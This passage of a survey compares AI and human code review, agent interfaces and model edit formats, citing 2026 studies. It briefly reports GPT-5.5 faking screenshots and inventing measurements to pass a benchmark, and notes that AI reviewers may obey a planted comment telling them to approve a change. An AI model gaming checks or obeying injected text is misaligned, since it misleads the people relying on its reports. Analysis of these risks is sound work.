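| Not adopted, approximately | 73,400 | 11,200 |

AI agents contributed as many adopted suggestions as people did, but developers had to read and turn down more than six times as many suggestions from agents as from people. Not all of the suggestions they turned down were bad. In a sample of 383 that developers had answered but not adopted, 28.7% were incorrect, and in 24.0% of cases the developer fixed the problem another way.

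Meta's older AI reviewer may have found serious problems but surrounded them with minor comments. Security made up 2.0% of its comments and 19.1% of people's, while best practices made up 30.8% of its comments and 7.2% of people's. Meta's researchers report that it neglected the most important problems, but they compared AI comments of all kinds with only those human comments that had led to a code change. When they selected AI comments in a similar way, the mix of categories was nearly the same as in the human comments.

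### Faster decisions, but not clearly better ones

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of agent-written pull requests when only automated reviewers had commented, compared with 68.4% when only people had. They classed most of the automated comments on unmerged pull requests as noise and concluded that AI should assist human reviewers, not replace them. That may be good advice, but these results don't establish it. People may not comment on pull requests they don't want, which would leave those with only automated comments. The study also didn't measure noise in the comments on merged pull requests, so it can't show that noise explains the gap in merge rates.

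The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects as they moved from human reviewers to simple AI reviewers and then to AI agents. In projects that adopted AI gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to about 6.0 days per 1,000 changed lines. In those that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to about 5.9. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on simple AI reviewers early on.

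Measuring decision time per line may exaggerate the improvement. If every decision takes two days, a 200-line change works out to 10 days per 1,000 lines and a 400-line change to 5, and reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes in the two groups that sped up. But in those groups, decisions were also less likely to take more than two days when agents started the review or several agents took part, so some of the speed-up is probably real.

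Review quality didn't improve, at least by the study's measure, which counts warning signs such as a missing description or more than 500 changed lines. In projects that adopted simple AI reviewers early, the share of pull requests with a warning sign rose. The increase came mainly from one sign: the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that checks everything triggers this sign automatically. The study didn't count faults, so it can't show whether more got through.

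It does show that people sometimes add little. In most reviews that agents started or dominated, an agent summarised the change and a person then wrote one short comment. One such comment, written just before a merge, was "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me."

### Plain text that few people review

Many projects now contain instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These short Markdown documents tell an agent which commands to run, which conventions to follow and which files to leave alone. One careless line can change how agents behave throughout the project, and no compiler or test will reject it. The files are very easy to read and diff, so they should suit human review well.

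Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied how projects review changes to these files:

| Stage reached | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Changed an instruction file | 2,870 |
| Received a real comment from another person or an AI | 2,149 |
| Received one about the instruction file | 1,200 |
| Received one that raised a concern about its content | 792 |

The paper reports that 71.9% of the changes had no substantive review, although these counts give 72.4%. In 949 cases, reviewers commented on other parts of the pull request but not on the instruction file. This fits the case for separating changes, since 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, most often code. Two thirds only added text to instruction files. When a file is new, the diff is the whole document with plus signs, so it doesn't help a reviewer see where to look.

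Reviewers who did engage found real problems. One pointed out that a new permission would let an agent read a file of secret settings and send the contents to a language model. Human reviewers most often said that something was missing, while AI reviewers focused on formatting and structure.

Yang and colleagues then gave three coding agents the full projects and asked them to review 446 of the pull requests. People had raised 1,912 concerns about these, which the researchers had checked by hand:

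| Reviewer | Model | Concerns recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 (3.9%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |
| All three together | | 132 (6.9%) |

In one case, a file mentioned a folder that didn't exist. A person had flagged this, but OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure. The reviewing agents may also have loaded the file as instructions, in which case they were following the rules they were supposed to question.

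The paper attributes these results to the task rather than to any one model, which seems premature. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were very short dismissals that didn't discuss the instructions, so better prompting might help a lot. The agents used their standard review commands, stronger models have come out since, and the scoring gave no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't raised. AI reviewers do much better on code. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which individual tools found 20–32% of the issues.

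### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, draws the opposite conclusion and argues that agents should replace people as the normal reviewers of code. The essay makes three main claims:

- Agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, including finding defects, enforcing standards and explaining the code to colleagues.
- Having agents write code and people approve it can't last. Reviewers can't keep up, so they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests.
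- Review takes up 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and its benefits shrink as agents find more of the faults.

People would still approve high-risk changes, unusual designs, and code that the law requires a named person to take responsibility for. They would also step in when an agent is unsure.

The second claim has good support. People miss many silent defects even in short functions, and nobody can carefully read 10,000 lines a day. But the weakness of human review doesn't show that AI review is better. Monperrus bases the case for agents' ability partly on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, most of which leading agents solve. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can write a fix that passes the tests, not whether it can spot a fault in a change that already passes. None of the studies discussed here compares how many faults people and current agents catch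 in the same changes.

Monperrus also considers the objection that a model may overlook the very mistakes it tends to make. The proposed remedies include specialised models for security and several independent reviewers who must all agree. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss different things. If four reviewers each found at least 20% of the issues independently, together they should find at least

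1 − (1 − 0.20)⁴ = 59%.

In the benchmark that Yang and colleagues cite, four tools together found 41.5% of the issues. Evidently, either the tools share weaknesses or some issues are hard for all of them to find, as in Panko's spreadsheet experiments.

Estes and colleagues want to keep the pull request because it also records the reasons for a change and who is accountable for it. An agent's approval can be part of that record, but the agent can't be held responsible if the shop overcharges its Belgian customers. Monperrus's exceptions partly answer this objection, so the remaining dispute is mostly about which changes count as high-risk. Someone has to decide that before the review begins, when a wrong delivery fee can look like a routine change.

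### What text offers when software does the reading

If software does most of the reading, it matters less whether people can read the format, but text is still useful because simple programs can check it against exact rules. The shop could use a program that compares the old and new fee files and rejects any pull request that changes the fee for a country the owner didn't name. It would check all 10,000 lines in seconds and wouldn't miss a change to Belgium's fee. It would catch only the kinds of fault that someone had written a rule for, so an AI reviewer could look for the others.

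A diff also makes an AI reviewer's work easier to check, because the reviewer can point to a line and a person can check that line without reading the rest.

People can also review a random sample of the changes that AI reviewers have approved. Suppose that 5% of them contain a fault and that a person who reads a faulty change recognises the fault 40% of the time. The chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of k changes is

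1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.4)ᵏ.

A person has to check 149 changes to reach 95%, or 59 if they never miss a fault. Sampling won't stop most faults, but it can show that an AI reviewer is letting too many through.

None of this requires text files. A program can read the cells of a workbook, or fetch the fees from the admin system if it has an API, and apply the same rule. Text mainly saves the work of building a separate reader for each format.

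Using AI reviewers also carries a risk, because they may obey instructions hidden in what they read. Someone could add a comment to the fee file telling the reviewer to approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. A program that only compares the fees would ignore the comment.

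## How much ability does an agent lose if it avoids the screen?

None of these checks matters if the agent can't do the job. An agent that works only through files, commands or an API may not be able to reach functions that a person would find in a menu. In some studies from 2026, agents do better through the screen, and in others they do far better without it.

All of them compare ways of acting, so they don't directly test storage formats, which are a separate choice.

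### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

The most careful comparison is *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. CLI stands for command-line interface, where the user types commands instead of clicking. Each task had the same instruction, starting state and automatic checks whether the agent used the screen or commands. GUI agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. Command-based agents used CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for desktop programs. An agent passed a task only if it passed every check.

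The best GUI agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-based agent, OpenAI's Codex with the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%, but averaged 188 seconds per task compared with the GUI agent's 456.

Much of the shortfall came from missing commands. Codex compared the commands' code with the checks and judged that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. It then repaired or added commands until every check was covered, and the command-based agent's score rose to 69.3%. That figure is an upper bound, because Codex had access to the checks when it made the repairs, and someone writing commands for future tasks would not.

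The comparison also mixes models. The 69.3% is GPT-5.5's score and the 59.1% is GPT-5.4's, and the researchers didn't test GPT-5.5 through the screen. They tested three models both ways, and all three scored much lower with the original commands than through the screen. GPT-5.4 dropped from 59.1% to 24.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 from 55.9% to 24.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 49.1% to 25.2%.

The results for the best agents vary a lot by kind of work:

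| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| 3D modelling | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
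| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Slides | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Video calls | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |

The task counts, which can be worked out from the percentages, are small in some categories. In web browsing, three more passes would add 18 points. After the repairs, the agent passed two fewer spreadsheet tasks and three fewer document tasks, differences that could easily be due to chance.

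Agents did better at visual design with commands than with the screen, because many of the tasks concerned a diagram's pages, shapes and labels, which agents could set directly with commands.

### Missing commands and missed menus

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also read 80 failed runs from each of the two best agents. They attributed 93.8% of the command-based agent's failures to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. In one task, agents had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, an audio editor. Every GUI agent did this through the menus, but every command-based agent failed because the commands didn't reliably write the labels into the saved project.

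Hidden defaults also caused trouble. When a person creates an object on screen, the program fills in a name, an identifier and other values. An agent that uses commands may have to supply these itself, and can produce a file that looks right but has the wrong identifiers. For example, if the shop's admin page gave each new country a standard tax setting, a command that adds a country might leave that setting empty.

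GUI agents failed in other ways. In 61.3% of their failed runs, they did steps in the wrong order, missed a confirmation or stopped too soon. In the other 38.7%, they couldn't find the right control. One task was to make a four-page diagram in draw.io, a drawing program. All the GUI agents failed. In the runs the researchers examined, they ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn. All the command-based agents succeeded by creating the pages and shapes directly.

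Telling the GUI agent exactly which menus to use made it faster but hardly more successful. On 176 tasks, step-by-step instructions cut the average time from 397 to 315 seconds but raised the pass rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task.

The study didn't allow agents to edit the output files directly, which is a big limitation for anyone choosing an output format. The researchers wanted to separate the effect of the interface from general coding ability, and they note that an unrestricted agent might do better. A draw.io file can be plain XML, which a coding agent could write without any special command. The study therefore doesn't measure how well agents write text artifacts. It also covers only applications that CLI-Anything supports, so it leaves out software with no commands at all.

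### A much larger gap in favour of code

Xie and Chen (2026), in *ASIL*, report a far larger difference, in the opposite direction. ASIL (Agent-Software Interaction Layer) describes a program's state to the agent as JSON and offers actions such as setting a value or renaming a layer. Behind each action, an adapter edits a file, runs a script or calls a service. Xie and Chen used 380 tasks, of which 300 involved a single application and 80 involved several:

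| Model | ASIL, up to 15 steps | Screen, up to 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 26.6% |

Agents using ASIL averaged fewer than five actions per task. Sonnet's score when using the screen falls to 17.9% if only the first 15 steps count.

The comparison favoured ASIL, as Xie and Chen acknowledge. Its prompts included hints about what would count as success, taken from the program that graded the tasks, while the prompts for using the screen contained only the task. When they ran GPT-5.4 with ASIL on 30 tasks, it passed 29 with the hints and 26 without. If removing the hints lowered its score by the same ten percentage points across all 380 tasks, GPT-5.4 would still score about 72% with ASIL.

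The other checks without hints compared ASIL with existing programmatic interfaces. On 60 tasks in LibreOffice, an office suite, ASIL beat the suite's own programming interface by 28 to 38 points. On 20 draw.io tasks, ASIL tied with an existing agent interface when the model was GPT-5.4 and did worse when it was Sonnet. These tests show how much programmatic interfaces differ from one another, but they didn't involve the screen.

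The two Sonnet scores may not measure the same thing. The 81.2% probably includes partial credit, since no whole number of tasks out of 380 gives that percentage, whereas the 26.6% counts only complete passes. With partial credit, Sonnet's screen score is 30.3%, so the gap between the two scores changes little.

The very low screen scores are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* through the screen, but only 6.6% in this study, and 15.0% on an easier set of 60 tasks. Sonnet did worse than GPT-5.4 in *GUI vs. CLI* but four times as well in this study. The tasks in this study are harder, but the software that connects GPT-5.4 to the screen may also be at fault. In one LibreOffice task, the agent used up its steps by pasting the same thing over and over. The 75-point gap is therefore a poor guide to what an agent with a well-made connection to the screen would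 lose or gain by avoiding it.

On the LibreOffice tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 98.6 whether the adapter edited the saved file directly or sent commands through a script.

### Coding agents on a test made for the screen

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can write files and scripts freely, so they come closer to the unrestricted case. A blog post, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), reports how they did on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used set of desktop tasks for testing GUI agents:

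| Model | Through the screen | As a coding agent | As a coding agent, after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

The audit changed 39% of Codex's failures to passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the checker had rejected a valid result. Codex's share was much higher, perhaps because the checks were written for files that look as if someone had made them by clicking. The post gives no audited scores for screen use, which might also rise a little. For GPT-5.5, avoiding the screen lowers the score on this test by 7 to 25 points, probably closer to 7.

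*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found almost no loss in a similar test. On OSWorld, an agent that couldn't see the screen was about as accurate as the same model with vision, and took half as many steps. Some OSWorld tasks evidently don't need a GUI, even though the benchmark is meant to test GUI agents.

Agents have become much better at using the screen. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, lists 43.9% as the best score in July 2025 for a model working through the screen alone. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 83.4%. The top entry, at 90.2%, was an agent system that could also run code.

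Clicking still causes errors. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of only the final result. Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure, and the failures included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the goal.

### Adding code without giving up the screen

An agent can also use both the screen and code. In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model writes short programs that mix clicks, shell commands and calculations. They tested it with eight models on 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a newer and harder benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the benchmark's tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have about 27 checkpoints each. The partial score credits the checkpoints an agent passes, even if it doesn't finish the task.

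Compared with using only the screen, the system raised the mean partial score from 45.3 to 64.9 and cut the number of steps by 53.0%. A step is one call to the model, and one call can produce a long program, so the agents didn't necessarily do half as much work. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, improved from 67.1 to 75.7 and fully completed 46.3% of the tasks, up from 36.6%.

For four of the models, the researchers also tried an intermediate version, with the screen and a shell but without the combined programs:

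| Model | Screen only | Screen and shell | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |

More than half of each model's gain came with the shell. The rest came from the combined programs and from other changes, such as letting the model decide when to look at the screen. Because every version kept the screen, these results show how much agents lose by avoiding code, but not by avoiding the screen.

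The programs can check their own work as they run. In one task, the agent's program copied an email draft from the screen, compared it with a saved version, and clicked "Send" only if the two matched. Reviewers can also read the program's text, though someone watching the screen would see less of what happened between steps. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues, OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 Astra now recommends such programs over its earlier tool for sending clicks and keystrokes.

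Some work needs both interfaces. Each of WeaveBench's 114 tasks combines the screen with code. For example, an agent might notice a fault on a monitoring dashboard, edit the server's settings and check the dashboard again. Agents with only the screen completed at most 1.8% of the tasks, and agents with only commands at most 3.5%. With both, the best agent completed 41.2%. The single-interface scores are low partly because Li and colleagues included only tasks that seemed to need both. Agents with only the screen also ran out of room for more screenshots before they finished.

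The benchmark's grader inspected each agent's trace as well as its result. GPT-5.5 appeared to pass 53.5% of the tasks based on results alone, but its pass rate fell to 33.3% once the grader looked for shortcuts such as faked screenshots and invented measurements.

### Do the strongest agents do equally well either way?

Aggarwal and Welleck wrote in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026) that the strongest agents now perform comparably through the screen and through APIs. They cite *ApprenticeBench* (2026), a benchmark from NeoCognition, and say that agents sometimes do better on it through the screen. They don't give the scores or describe the tasks, so it is hard to tell how widely the claim applies.

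Their own experiment supports a narrower claim. They wrote software for four jobs, with a screen interface and an API that offered the same operations, and had Gemini Flash models use both:

| Job | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions through a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Selecting parts of objects in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
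| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The gap between working through the screen and working through the API never exceeds four points. This suggests that a capable model loses little by avoiding the screen if the API has no missing commands. Aggarwal and Welleck built their API to match the screen, but most office software doesn't have one that complete. Also, none of the four jobs resembles editing a budget or changing a delivery fee.

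### Why the results differ so much

Coverage explains a lot, but commands also differ in how easy they are to use. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) compared several programmatic interfaces on 368 tasks in eight applications. Agents completed 17.4% of the tasks with CLI-Anything and 68.5% with the functions that the applications offer to programmers. *GUI vs. CLI* used the same CLI-Anything collection, so its 48.2% may reflect a weak set of commands more than any general disadvantage of avoiding the screen.

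Wu and colleagues also gave agents the same 255 tasks in older and newer releases of six applications. With both models tested, agents did better in the newest release of every application than in the oldest. In QGIS, a mapping program, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. One task was to make a map with the data grouped into equal ranges. In the old release, the agent had to build 11 ranges by hand and failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single operation for this, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

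From such cases, the researchers identify three properties that help agents:

- Discoverability: the agent can find out what operations exist and how to call them.
- Granularity: one operation does roughly what a user would ask for, so the agent needs fewer calls.
- Observability: the agent can read the result back and check it.

The third property also helps reviewers, since nobody can compare the delivery fees before and after a change without a way to read them.

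Newer models do better with poor commands. With CLI-Anything's original commands, Codex passed 24.3% of the tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* with GPT-5.4 and 48.2% with GPT-5.5. The commands were the same both times, so missing commands can't fully explain GPT-5.4's lower score. Models have also become better at using the screen. Aggarwal and Welleck cite earlier work in which the advantage of having an API shrank across generations of Claude.

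Step limits matter most for agents that click. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with up to 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, according to Yutori. Longer tasks also leave more room for error. If each step succeeds with probability r and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability

rⁿ.

If each step has a 99% chance of success (r = 0.99), an agent has a 95% chance of completing 5 steps without an error, 74% for 30 steps and 8% for 250. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that the average number of steps per task grew from under 30 in the original benchmark to over 250. Real agents notice and correct some mistakes, so their success rate falls less steeply. Still, an interface that replaces 30 clicks with one command removes many chances for error.

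Work that depends on visual judgement may also be difficult because the agent lacks the necessary actions. Xie and Chen included 24 hard photo-editing tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed none of them with ASIL. Showing the agent screenshots didn't help on a separate set of 44 tasks in the same program, where it averaged 44.1 without them and 43.7 with them. Xie and Chen suspect that ASIL's actions couldn't express the edits the photos needed. An agent may see that a face is too dark, but it still needs a way to select and brighten it.

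### The cost of giving software a programmatic interface

Wu and colleagues point out that most desktop applications have no general-purpose command line. The command lines that do exist often cover only a few functions, such as importing and exporting files. Someone therefore has to build the missing interface before an agent can avoid the screen.

Agents can now do part of this work. Wu and colleagues' system, ANIS, finds the functions in a running program, turns them into commands, and keeps only those whose effect on the saved file it can verify. With these commands, agents completed 72.3% of the 368 tasks, compared with 68.5% when they used the programmers' functions directly, and used about 73% fewer tokens. Adding commands for whole goals raised the completion rate to 74.5%. The gain in ability is small, so the main benefit is lower token use.

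ASIL needs more preparation. In one example, GPT-5.4 took 25 seconds to turn a 97-line description of Gitea, a code-hosting site, into a working adapter with two actions. But real applications need far more than two actions, and people still have to review how ASIL reaches each program's functions and any special connections it needs.

Whether this pays off depends on how often the agent does the job. If an interface takes B seconds to build and saves s seconds per task, it breaks even after

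B / s

tasks. In *GUI vs. CLI*, the agent with repaired commands took 163 seconds per task and the best GUI agent took 456, a saving of 293. An interface that takes eight hours to build would then break even after about 98 tasks. This treats an hour of a programmer's time as equal to an hour of an agent's, so the true number is probably higher. On the other hand, it ignores the value of having changes that people can review. A shop that changes its delivery fees twice a year won't recover the cost through speed alone.

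An agent can operate some programs only through the screen. ASIL needs a file format it can read, a scripting language or a service it can call, and Xie and Chen exclude programs that offer none of these. Any diff of work done in those programs has to come from what someone can export or copy out afterwards.

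## Does the form in which a model writes its edits matter?

When an agent changes a text file without using the screen, its model writes the change in an edit format and the surrounding software applies it. The format affects how often edits fail and how much they cost, but it has much less effect on what a reviewer sees.

### One change written three ways

Suppose the shop now delivers to 80 countries and keeps five lines of settings for each, so its fee file has 400 lines. The owner asks an agent to raise all three Austrian fees by 2 euros, which changes three lines.

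The model can write the whole file again, copying the other 397 lines. It can also write a search-and-replace block, which gives the old text and then the new:

```
SEARCH
austria:
  standard: 5.00
  express: 9.00
  pickup: 3.00
REPLACE WITH
austria:
  standard: 7.00
  express: 11.00
  pickup: 5.00
```

Or it can write a unified diff, the format that Git prints:

```
--- a/fees.yaml
+++ b/fees.yaml
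@@ -21,5 +21,5 @@
 austria:
-  standard: 5.00
-  express: 9.00
-  pickup: 3.00
+  standard: 7.00
+  express: 11.00
+  pickup: 5.00
   free_above: 50
```

The line with @@ means that this part starts at line 21 and covers five lines in both the old and the new file. At roughly eight tokens a line, the three forms compare like this:

| Form | Tokens, roughly | How software applies it | How it goes wrong |
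|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 3,200 | Replaces the old file | The model miscopies or drops a line |
| Search-and-replace | 80 | Finds the old text and swaps in the new | The old text doesn't match exactly, or matches in several places |
| Unified diff | 95 | Goes to the numbered line and checks the lines around it | The line numbers or surrounding lines are wrong |

A whole file always applies, so nothing warns anyone about a copying mistake. If the model miscopies one line in 10,000 (an invented rate), the chance of at least one mistake in 397 lines is

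1 − 0.9999³⁹⁷ = 3.9%.

A search for "standard: 5.00" alone would match Belgium's fee as well as Austria's. Many tools reject such an edit. The edit tool in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, fails if the old text is missing or appears more than once, according to the instructions reproduced in *AT-AT* (2026). Other tools change the first match, which in this file might be Albania's.

### Solve rates at Meta and on later models

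Meta compared the formats while building an agent that repairs failing tests. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, gave models 210 tasks, each with the file to change and instructions derived from a human fix. The model therefore didn't have to find the fault, only to write an edit that made the test pass. Llama-405B solved these shares of the tasks:

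| Edit format | Brief instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unified diff | 26% | 30% |
| Line diff (only the changed lines, with their numbers) | 20% | 26% |
| Search-and-replace | 42% | 53% |

When models wrote unified diffs, they sometimes gave line numbers that didn't exist in the file. Maddila and colleagues also suspect that the plus and minus signs are unnatural for a model trained mostly on ordinary code.

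Llama-405B is from 2024, and today's models are far stronger. Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, tested slightly newer ones on 1,000 real code changes. They gave each model the old and new code and asked it to write the difference, then checked whether applying its answer to the old code gave exactly the new code:

| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
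| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 7% |

The three larger models did better with search-and-replace than with unified diffs by 12 to 16 points, compared with 16 to 23 for Llama-405B in Meta's test. The smallest model did far worse with search-and-replace. Wrong line numbers can't explain much of the larger models' trouble with unified diffs, because the researchers ignored the numbers unless they needed them to locate a change. GPT-4.1 did worse (69%) with unified diffs without line numbers, perhaps because most diffs in its training data had them.

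A model's familiarity with a format seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on its own patch format, and the model used that format more than half the time unless the instructions spelled out the unified format. Other models struggle with OpenAI's format. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) tested 16 models on bugs planted in the code of React, a web programming library, and found that OpenAI's format was the worst of three for nearly every model. About half of Grok 4's patches in that format failed.

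Bölük's own format labels each line with a short code computed from its content, and the model refers to lines by these labels instead of copying the old text. If the file has changed since the model read it, the labels no longer match and the software rejects the edit. Switching from patches to this format raised the success rate of Grok Code Fast 1 from 6.7% to 68.3%.

A smaller test, nwyin's *Hashline vs Replace*, found no such advantage over search-and-replace. It ran three models on 20 tasks in each of three programming languages. On average, search-and-replace succeeded 79% of the time and a labelled-line format 76%. Success rates varied far more between models than between formats, from about 60% for GPT-4.1 mini to over 80% for the other two.

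Some agents now choose the format to suit the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026, notes that OpenCode gives GPT models a patch format and most other models a search-and-replace format. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may be different for them.

### What each format costs

In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) tested four formats using a program instead of a model to write the edits. The program wrote 97 edits with known correct results in each format, applied them and checked the outcomes. The fourth format, Liu's own, lists ranges of lines to copy from the old file and writes out only the new text.

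| Format | Average tokens | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 273.5 | 0 |
| Unified diff | 68.4 | 0 |
| Search-and-replace | 47.8 | 11 |
| Copied line ranges | 48.0 | 0 |

(The paper's own totals give an average of 45.4 for copied line ranges, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the comparison.)

All 11 failures happened because the search text appeared more than once and the software changed the first match. A tool that requires a unique match would have rejected those edits, and a model could then have added a line or two to the search text.

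Every edit was correct to begin with, so these results measure the formats and not any model's skill. Whole files score perfectly only if the model copies everything correctly, and the two formats with line numbers do so only if it gets the numbers right. When Liu shifted the ends of the copied ranges at random by up to one line, only 15% of the edits still gave exactly the right result.

The number of tokens a diff saves also depends on the length of the file. A whole rewrite took about ten times as many tokens as a unified diff on prose documents, but about the same number on short Python functions.

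Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, did test models. They trained copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, each on a different format, and averaged their scores on Python editing tasks:

| Format | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff | 33.2% |
| Unified diff, with line numbers added to the input | 37.7% |
| Changed lines located by surrounding text | 54.4% |
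| Rewritten block, such as a loop | 56.0% |
| Rewritten function | 57.3% |
| Rewritten function or whole code, whichever is shorter | 58.0% |

Even after training, and with line numbers included in its input, the model did badly with unified diffs. It recovered most of the lost performance when the format no longer required line numbers. It recovered the rest when it rewrote complete blocks or functions, probably because it no longer had to write disconnected fragments of code.

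The adaptive version in the last row learned from examples that always used the shorter form. Cheng and colleagues say that it cuts costs by over 30% on long code. On 80 longer tasks where they also report accuracy, the version that rewrites functions used 26% fewer tokens than whole code and solved slightly more tasks. Models don't seem to choose well between forms without training. Given instructions and one example, GPT-5 picked the shorter of block rewriting and whole code only 56.5% of the time, compared with 91% for the trained 7B model.

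### How forgiving should the software be?

Models sometimes get the old text slightly wrong, for instance by using four spaces where the file has two. Tolerant matching lets the software apply the edit anyway. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that tries nine methods in turn. It starts with an exact match, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines, then looks for a block with the right first and last lines and a roughly similar middle. Later methods ignore indentation. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, goes further and sends failed edits to a language model for repair.

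Tolerant matching saves retries, but it can turn a visible failure into a silent one. Suppose the model leaves the country's name out of its search text and misremembers one of the fees. Exact matching would find nothing and return an error. Tolerant matching might match Belgium's block because it looks similar, and the diff would show what looks like an ordinary change to Belgium's fees. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they applied unified diffs by line number without checking the surrounding lines. Nearly every diff applied, but many damaged the code.

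Tolerance may also be less useful than its popularity suggests. In nwyin's test, the tolerant steps never came into play in 134 edits. Of the 20 edits that failed, about 11 searched for text that the model had made up, about eight included line numbers by mistake, and only one failed because of stray spaces.

According to a footnote in *Harness Engineering*, the old version of Mistral's coding agent used approximate matching only to write better error messages, never to apply an edit. The paper nevertheless presents the agent as having moved from tolerant to exact matching within three months, and suggests that stronger models need less tolerance. Safety is a better argument for strict matching, since a rejected edit requires another attempt, while a misplaced one may reach customers.

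### Do strict output schemas make models worse?

Agents often send an edit as a structured call, with separate fields for the file name, the old text and the new text. A schema defines these fields, and the software can enforce it by blocking any token that would break it. Early reports that this damages a model's reasoning are now mostly of historical interest, because later work has separated several causes of the reported damage.

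*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes asking for JSON from enforcing it. Asking changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 1.2 points, but lowered the older Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy on hard maths problems fell to 10% when it had to reply with a function call, because it answered without working through the problem. A lighter mode that required only valid JSON reduced accuracy little. It therefore makes sense to let a model reason freely before it fills in the fields.

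Very large schemas remain a problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested one with 369 fields, and the structured modes of three major providers never produced valid output for it. An edit call needs only a few fields, so the more relevant risk is what *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema". For example, a call that raises Belgium's fee by mistake can still fit the schema.

### The reviewer's diff comes from the stored files

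Git compares stored versions of a file, so a correct change to the Austrian fees produces the same diff, with three lines removed and three added, whether the model wrote 3,200 tokens or 80.

A model that has trouble writing unified diffs can still store its work in formats that people can diff. It can write its edits as search-and-replace blocks, or in whatever other form it handles best, and software can compute a unified diff for the reviewer, even before the edit takes effect. According to *Harness Engineering*, a coding agent called Pi previews edits this way.

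### Whole-file rewriting and unrequested changes

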